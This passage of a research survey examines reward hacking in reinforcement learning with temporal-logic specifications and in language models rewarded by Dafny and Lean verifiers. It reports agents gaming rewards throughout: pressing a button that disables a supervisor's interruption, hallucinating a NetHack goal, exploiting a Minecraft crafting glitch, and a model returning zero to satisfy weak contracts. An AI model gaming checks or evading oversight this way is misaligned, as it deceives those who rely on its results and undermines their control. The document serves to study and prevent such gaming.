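For the agent with the penalty, the proxy rose by 3, with two deliveries and one penalised event. The agent had covered nothing, so it must have been holding a piece when time ran out. Osei defines this as one of the two forms of gaming, yet describes the gaming as eliminated. For the other agent, Osei reports an increase of 2, but 20 squares look clean at the start, which would give 22 rather than 23.

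The improvement probably came only partly from the penalty. The agent with the penalty also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards those of the agent without the penalty. Osei could write the penalty only because both exploits were known in advance.

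### Requirements left out

Li and colleagues, who introduced robustness rewards for TLTL, presented temporal logic as a response to reward hacking. They argued that a robot can exploit an imperfect reward, whereas a formula can capture what the designer requires. But a formula captures only the requirements that someone writes down. In the cleaning grid, "eventually every square looks clean" would still let the agent hide dirt with the rug, as the proxy reward did.

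A single clause can determine whether a specification rewards an agent for escaping supervision. In one of Bacchiani's gridworld experiments, the agent has to reach a goal, a supervisor may interrupt it on the way, and a button disables the interruption. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents trained on F goal ∧ G ¬button avoided it in all 50. They satisfied the formula half of the time, which is the highest probability possible without pressing the button. Without the second clause, the formula would have rewarded pressing the button, because that makes the agent more likely to reach the goal.

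People often leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained to hold plasma steady inside a fusion reactor. It surprised the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that controller again, so the team removed those coils from the available actions and trained a new controller. A logical specification such as "the plasma is always stable" would have allowed the same solution, though the team didn't use one.

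### Labels that are true for the wrong reason

An agent can also satisfy a complete formula by making a label true without doing what the label stands for. In one NetHack task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues rewarded exploration with a model trained on a language model's judgements of progress, and their agent passed the success check 40 per cent of the time without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. Eventually a monster looked like the Oracle, and the checking program detected the Oracle's symbol next to the agent. The task's formula is F oracle, and the labelling function wrongly marked oracle as true. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, possibly because they explored less well.

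Agents also exploited the reward when OpenAI trained them to craft a series of tools in Minecraft. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory without having been crafted. The player cannot use it, but the reward program counted it. Agents that learned this trick never made the real crafting table they needed for a pickaxe. Agents that had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games did not get stuck this way, probably because they already knew how to craft properly.

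### Labels that are uncertain

On a robot with a camera, labels are often guesses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, a different group from the one that introduced TLTL, studied agents that know the reward machine but cannot observe which propositions are true. The agent estimates the machine's state from a model's guesses and chooses its actions accordingly. The paper compares three ways of making this estimate:

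- the naive method accepts the likeliest label at each step as certain;
- independent updating keeps probabilities, but treats the guess at each step as new evidence;
- temporal dependency modelling trains a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history.

In one test, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it could not reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. With the naive method, it often dug at a nearby square that it thought had a 60 per cent chance of containing gold but that actually contained pyrite, recorded the gold as found, and left. With independent updating, the robot dug in the same places repeatedly. For a square with an estimated 30 per cent chance of containing gold, this method puts the chance of having found some at 51 per cent after two digs and at 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The real chance stays at 30 per cent, because either every dig there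 yields gold or none does.

The same error kept a cleaning robot out of the kitchen. Each of its three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot could check only by going in. Independent updating treated every step outside as another chance that the chore was done. After ten steps, the estimated probability that each chore was done had reached 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent, so the robot stayed in the hall. The naive method worked on this task but failed at a traffic light. The agent drove through the junction in reverse so it couldn't see the light, and the method recorded no violation because the light was more likely not to be red.

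Temporal dependency modelling avoided all of these errors. Agents that used it learned about as fast, on average over eight runs, as agents with access to the true labels. But the method needs training data that records the machine's true state, and the researchers collected 2,000 episodes of it for each of the three larger environments.

These failures are not reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the environment gave the true reward during training and the agents gained nothing from their mistakes. But a robot in the field may have no source of true labels. If the program had also computed the reward from the estimated state, the agents would have earned reward for digging repeatedly in one place and for reversing through a red light.

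When a program learns the reward machine from experience, noisy labels can also make it learn the wrong machine. The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives less weight to histories with uncertain labels and learns a new machine whenever the current one probably misclassifies a history. Its agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

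### Clauses that never come into play

Even with correct labels, an agent can satisfy part of a formula without ever facing the situation it covers. Bacchiani studies such vacuous satisfaction in FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, using the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires that whenever the agent visits a square marked "act", it later visits one marked "reset". Two eight-move routes lead safely to the goal. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, but the agent never has to reset anything on the second route.

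To detect this, Bacchiani's audit checks whether each successful run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible, which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The route that avoids "act" would still satisfy the formula, so the reset requirement mattered only on the other route, which would not. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs in which the reset requirement did not matter. For example, a policy that satisfies the formula in 80 of 100 episodes, and goes through "act" and "reset" in 20 of those 80, has a score of 0.75. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

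A high score may be unavoidable, so the audit also computes the lowest possible score among policies that satisfy the formula with at least a given probability. In FrozenLake this is 0. The audit then compares each trained policy with others that have nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. Agents with a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula scored on average 0.24 higher than comparable policies (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.33). Agents with an added potential scored 0.17 lower (interval 0.06 to 0.27 lower). Agents with only the task reward showed no clear difference.

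Both routes earned the same amount under each of these rewards, so the difference must come from the learning process. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but it can affect which one the agent finds. The result held for a second learning algorithm and for rewards ten times larger or smaller, but it comes from a single small grid.

Vacuous satisfaction is sometimes what the designer wants. If "act" stands for starting a fire and "reset" for putting it out, the agent should never start one. But if the agent ought to do "act", the designer has left out the clause F act, and the agent has exploited the omission. In either case, successful runs that avoid "act" provide no evidence of what the agent would do after it. Bacchiani therefore advises preferring policies that exercise the clause linking "act" to "reset", and adding tests that force "act" to occur. Contracts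 for computer programs have the same weakness, so *SpecRL* (2026), which trains language models to write them, gives no reward for vacuous ones.

### Six explanations for one result

The audit sorts its findings into six regimes:

| Regime | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause to different degrees, depending on the training reward | The reset clause in FrozenLake |
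| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every reward | Taxi agents that all avoid the situation requiring maintenance |
| Attenuation | The role varies, but not with the reward | An office robot that may fetch coffee or mail first |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | The button that disables interruption |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards lead reliably to a satisfying policy and others do not | A grid with coloured squares to visit in order |
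| Ablation hazard | The planned test of a clause's influence is invalid | Most clauses in published specifications |

The satisfaction probability alone would hide several of these distinctions. All the policies in the office task satisfied the formula, and about half of them did not use a given fetching order, but no reward favored one order over another. In a water-tank task, by contrast, the physics forced the controller to switch modes, so the clauses about switching applied in every successful run. A designer should not attribute either pattern to training.

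Bacchiani computed these results exactly, which is possible only in small environments. In larger ones, a program could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs. The lowest possible score and the comparison groups would be harder to obtain, and identifying the regime would become a statistical judgement.

### Why weakening a clause can prove nothing

Bacchiani proved that weakening a clause, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. In FrozenLake, for example, weakening the reset requirement until it always holds leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Suppose every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, and some policy satisfies the original with probability 1. That policy also satisfies the weakened formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both derived rewards. The two trained agents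 may then differ only because they happened to learn different policies that are equally good.

The theorem also covers the potential-based shaping in these experiments. Bacchiani's potential is nonzero at the end of an episode, but it has one value for all accepted runs and a lower value for all rejected ones, so the shaped return still rises in proportion to the satisfaction probability. The proof does not cover bonuses that aren't potential-based.

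Bacchiani examined how often such tests are unsuitable, using 173 published specifications, of which 149 were formulas from the DeepLTL project and 24 were reward-machine tasks. These contain 4,526 places where a tester could change part of a specification. In 3,482 of them, the change produced the same specification as a change somewhere else, so retraining an agent could not reveal which part was responsible. An overlapping check flagged 1,297 parts as necessary for satisfying the specification at all. Only 631 places, or 14 per cent, passed the automatic checks. Bacchiani trained no agents on this corpus, so these figures do not measure how often agents satisfy specifications vacuously.

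A better experiment shows that specifications can still influence training. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on a formula that required visiting "act" and 50 on a formula that forbade it. Neither formula implies the other, so the theorem does not apply. Every agent learned to satisfy its own formula, and the two groups differed significantly in which squares they visited (p = 0.0005).

### How far derived rewards resist exploitation

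Rewarding the agent only once, when the automaton accepts, prevents exploitation by repetition. If the CoastRunners agent had earned 1 for finishing the race and nothing else, circling in the lagoon would have gained it no reward. The agent would also have had no reason to delay finishing, and the designers would have had no reward weights to get wrong. A one-time reward doesn't suit tasks that never end, such as "return to the station forever", because their rewards have to be repeatable.

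A single reward for success does nothing about omissions, however. The StarCraft researchers also trained agents without shaping, and the reward rose as expected. But the agents had learned to run off the edge of the battlefield, where the simulator handed their units to the game's built-in computer player, which was quite good at winning. The researchers fixed this by changing the simulator, since the reward already matched what they wanted.

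The single reward may also be too sparse to learn from. In Bacchiani's grid with coloured squares, the agent had to visit the colours in order and avoid walls and bombs. None of the 28 agents given only a single reward for satisfying the formula learned the task in up to 2 million episodes of training. With an added potential, all 28 succeeded within 3,000 episodes. Designers therefore have a strong reason to add rewards for progress, but protection against repetition then depends on the form of those rewards.

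One of Kwon and colleagues' baselines added 1 for every transition that brought the automaton closer to acceptance. Under the repaired key formula, an agent can exploit this reward by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key, because each drop moves the automaton back and each pickup earns another 1. At γ = 0.99, this loop is again worth about 50, compared with at most 3 for completing the task.

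That loop is inferred from the automaton's structure, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues saw a related exploit in practice, when their cart kept collecting an intermediate reward instead of going on to the final region. Potential-based rewards for progress would have removed the lasting advantage of both exploits.

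## Language models rewarded by proof checkers and formal contracts

A language model that writes a program also faces a long task with its reward at the end. It produces the program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a single wrong line can make the whole program incorrect. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer attaches a formal contract to each piece of code, with preconditions that the inputs must meet and postconditions that the output must meet. A verifier then tries to prove that the code fulfils its contract for every permitted input. The simplest reward based on this check is 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

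The usual alternative is to reward a program for passing tests, which cover only some inputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested whether language models could write wrong patches that pass the tests for 49 real software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. A proof covers every input the contract permits, so a model can earn reward for a wrong program only if the contract fails to rule that program out.

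Most work in this area trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that problem. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that this does not happen with a pass-or-fail reward. For K answers that each succeed with probability p, it is

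1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that eight answers include both a correct and an incorrect one is 0.99 at p = 0.5 but only 0.08 at p = 0.01, so a model that rarely succeeds learns little from most of its problems.

### A model that learned to return zero

Tan trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny problems and kept another 265 for validation. Each problem had an English description, a contract and an empty method to fill in. The reward was 1 if the verifier accepted the answer, 0.1 if the answer compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Answers that altered the contract or told the verifier to skip the proof also received 0.

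The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 within 430 training steps. An answer that compiles but fails verification earns 0.1, so the verifier must have accepted at least 53 per cent of the answers. By step 500 the training reward had reached 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539.

Tan read the answers to five validation problems, logged throughout training, and found that they had collapsed early on into short pieces of code that barely changed between checkpoints. Two patterns explained the high rewards, which could be mistaken for rapid progress in programming.

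In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model set the result to 0 and stopped. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the contract included a helper function that computed ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the function's output. The model called the function and returned its output.

The verifier was correct both times, because each program met its contract. The cowbell program is wrong, and its contract can be hacked like any specification that omits a requirement. The farm program returns the right area, so it would satisfy its user, but a model trained on such problems learns to copy answers instead of working them out. Five problems are too few to show how often either pattern occurred, so nobody knows how much of the 53 per cent came from real solutions.

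### Better contracts, rarer rewards

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny problems for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. On the 1,149 problems that passed this filter, the validation reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new set also drew on more sources and required a different answer format, so bad contracts may not explain the whole drop. Tan concludes that the choice of training problems is part of the reward function, because removing the exploitable ones made the reward more faithful but also sparser.

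A further run allowed up to four attempts per problem and showed the model the verifier's error messages after each failure. Success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75ᵗ⁻¹. The share of problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent, but this run also used a 30-billion-parameter model, so the gain can't be attributed to the messages. Judging by the logs, the model made little direct use of them. Of 90 successful validation episodes, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a failed first attempt, over half of the logged training episodes degenerated into empty or nearly empty answers. One of these was an empty method body that compiled but failed verification, and it received a reward of 0.1.

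### Partial credit for a proof

A verifier can supply a better partial reward than 0.1 for code that compiles. It splits a contract into proof obligations, such as "this array index stays within bounds", and reports which ones it could not prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of obligations proved for each type and reward the model with a weighted average of those shares. If postconditions have weight 1 and safety conditions have weight 0.5, a program with one of two postconditions and all four safety conditions proved scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.67.

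The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't earn credit by adding trivially true ones and proving them. A complete proof adds 2 to the score, changing the contract subtracts 1, and telling the verifier to assume what it should prove subtracts 3. A program that verifies only because the model weakened its contract therefore scores lower than a failed attempt that uses neither shortcut.

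Ma and colleagues compared this reward with a pass-or-fail one on two tasks, using the same 35-billion-parameter model. When the model had to write both the program and its proof, it succeeded on 93.5 per cent of the test problems with partial credit and 71.0 per cent without. When it only had to complete the proof of a given program, the figures were 76.7 and 75.2 per cent. The untrained model solved about two-thirds of the problems in both tasks, so initial success rates don't explain why partial credit helped so much more in the first. Part of the explanation may be that a second, previously trained model helped to finish proofs in the first task. In the pass-or-fail run, that helper had also been trained on pass-or-fail rewards, so the 22.5-point gap includes the effect of the reward on both models.

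This partial credit is not potential-based and can change which policy is best. A policy that always proves exactly 95 per cent of its obligations scores 0.95 but never completes a proof. A policy that completes the proof 30 per cent of the time and otherwise scores 0 averages only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Because a complete proof scores 3, this problem arises only when the chance of success is below a third.

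### Rewards for single steps in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic transforms what remains to be proved, and Lean reports an error where one fails. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn these reports into a reward for every tactic:

- 1 if the whole proof succeeds;
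- −0.05 if the proof fails but no error has occurred yet;
- −0.1 for the tactic with the first error and for everything after it.

If the third of five tactics fails, the rewards are −0.05, −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The fourth and fifth tactics count as failures even if Lean accepts them, because they build on a broken proof. When Kim and Yun dropped this rule, results got worse.

The algorithm subtracts the group's success rate from each of these rewards and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. It adds this to the ordinary GRPO signal for the whole proof. If one of four attempts succeeds, the step signal in the failed attempts is −0.30 before the error and −0.35 from the error on, so the algorithm discourages good steps almost as much as bad ones. The step rewards matter more when all four attempts fail, because the signal for the whole proof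 is then zero and the model can learn only from the difference between −0.05 and −0.1.

Kim and Yun relate their method to potential-based shaping. The ideal potential of an unfinished proof would be the probability that the model completes it, which rises with each sound step and drops to zero at the first error. They don't estimate this probability, but they show that, without discounting, the step rewards along any one proof can be written as changes in some potential, which they construct by working backwards from a value of 0 at the end.

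However, that is true of any list of rewards, and the resulting potential is different for every proof. The potential at the start is −5 for a successful proof with five tactics and 0.4 for the failed proof above, even though both start from the same state. The shaping theorem requires one potential per state. Here the rewards depend on whether the proof will eventually succeed, which can't yet be determined from the state. Kim and Yun therefore don't claim that the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same.

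They trained two models on 10,000 theorems and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate ones. The table gives the percentage of theorems that each model proved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts:

| Model | Test set | Attempts | Reward at the end only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
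| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The gains are consistent in direction but small, averaging just under 1 point, with stated standard deviations of up to 1 point. In at least one setting, STP-Lean with 64 attempts on MiniF2F, step rewards alone did worse than the whole-proof reward alone (56.8 against 57.9 per cent).

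One reason may be that a valid step isn't always useful. In a problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and then called a tactic for linear arithmetic, which can't deal with unknown functions. Lean accepted every substitution, so only the last step got the larger penalty, although the whole approach was hopeless. Similarly, a potential computed from an automaton doesn't reflect whether the agent is walking towards the door.

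### When the model writes the contract

When the model writes the contract as well as the program, the verifier's approval means much less than when the contract is given, since almost any program fulfils a weak enough contract. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined contracts that language models had written for Rust programs. Of those the verifier accepted, only 42.3 per cent got through three further checks without being flagged: one for triviality, one against example inputs and outputs, and one against a reference contract. One accepted contract, for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9]. The reference contracts weren't reliable either. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious ones and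 judged 36 to be probably defective.

*SpecRL* trains a model to write the contract for an existing program, and rewards it for rejecting outputs the program cannot produce. Before training, a pipeline runs each program on sample inputs and changes the outputs. The programs are deterministic, so every changed output is impossible. The reward is 0.05 for readable code, plus 0.15 if it compiles, another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and then 0.50 times the share of impossible outputs that the contract rejects.

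One program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The pipeline might propose 14, 100 and 3 as wrong answers for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. One contract requires a non-empty array and a result no smaller than any element. It rejects only the 3, for a total reward of 0.625, and accepts 99 vacuously because its precondition excludes the empty array. A second contract covers all arrays and also requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of its elements. It rejects every wrong answer except 99, for a total reward of 0.875.

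Trivial contracts, such as one whose postcondition is "true", receive zero reward. Without this rule, they would receive 0.50 for passing verification, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification. The model also receives zero if it changes the program or adds assumptions.

On a benchmark kept out of training, contracts from the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rejected an average of 24.3 per cent of the impossible outputs, up from 18.2 per cent before reinforcement learning. Training with a different reward, given when a contract was at least as strong as a reference contract, produced a figure of 17.6 per cent. The verifier accepted 10.4 per cent of the model's single attempts, nearly twice the rate before reinforcement learning. In an ablation on a smaller model, the researchers removed the reward for verification and rewarded rejections whether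 or not the contract passed, so a contract that rejected everything would score perfectly. The model's contracts then rejected more impossible outputs, but fewer of the contracts were true of the program than before reinforcement learning.

The method measures a contract against the program, so if the program has a bug, the ideal contract describes the bug.

### Checking the task before training

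*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) compares the behaviour described in a task with the behaviour its tests require. One language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third writes a connector that matches the inputs and outputs of the two. Lean then checks whether the intended function fails any test. If it does, no program can both behave as intended and pass, and an agent rewarded for passing would have to cheat. Lean's proof covers only the translations, so someone still has to judge whether they are faithful to the originals. A manual audit of 60 successful certificates found that 52 had faithful translations.

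They tried *SpecGuard* on 349 software tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. The best detection rate was 72.8 per cent, with Claude Fable 5, and the best rate of formal proof was 51.1 per cent, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, *SpecGuard* wrongly cleared 8.1 per cent of the altered tasks, while the same model acting as a judge without formal proofs cleared 39.8 per cent. But *SpecGuard* also returned "inconclusive" on 34.9 per cent, which the judge never did, so the judge flagged slightly more of the conflicts, about 60 per cent against 57. The judge also raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3 per cent against 6.0). The formal method adds proofs that others can check, and it reports when it has none. Of 22 conflicts from real software projects, *SpecGuard* found nine, proved eight of them and was inconclusive on twelve.

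A correct program for Cowbell Packing satisfies the contract by returning a number that is at least 0. The description and the contract are therefore compatible, and checking for contradictions between them would not reveal the flaw.

### From program text to sensors

The problem of missing requirements carries over directly to the grid and to robots, since the Dafny verifier was as exact as a reward can be and the model still exploited the contract. Testing a specification against behaviour it should reject, such as runs in which the robot's peg falls over, should carry over too. It would take more work than in *SpecRL*, where a program automatically produced over 54,000 impossible outputs for the training and validation programs. Changing the end of a robot's run doesn't make the run a failure, so a person or a trusted simulator has to identify the bad runs.

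The rule about first errors carries over only partly. It works when the agent steps into lava, because the automaton can never accept after that, but it would be wrong when the agent drops a key. The agent can pick the key up again, whereas a model writing a proof can't go back and repair an earlier line.

The gains from partial credit are harder to transfer to robots. Dafny and Lean check the text itself, so their reports of progress contain no sensor noise. Adding a tactic to a proof always has the same result, but a robot's movements can have different results each time. A proof also covers every permitted input, while a successful run shows only that the robot succeeded once.

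The connector in *SpecGuard*, which decides what the terms of one formal text correspond to in another, is the part most like a labelling function. It was also the weakest part. Biyani and Dvijotham traced 69 per cent of 99 wrong verdicts to it and none to Lean's proof checking. This step would probably be even harder if the input came from cameras instead of formal text.

The direction of labeling errors matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments in which the true reward was known exactly for every answer. Training against a flawed verifier lowered the true reward, and this loss rose 2.3 times as steeply with the verifier's error when the verifier accepted bad answers as when it rejected good ones. The dangerous mistakes here would be reporting that the agent holds the key when it doesn't and missing that it has stepped on lava. If the result holds for sensors,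 a designer should have the program report the key only when it is fairly sure and lava whenever it is in doubt. Some good runs would then fail, because a single false report of lava is permanent.
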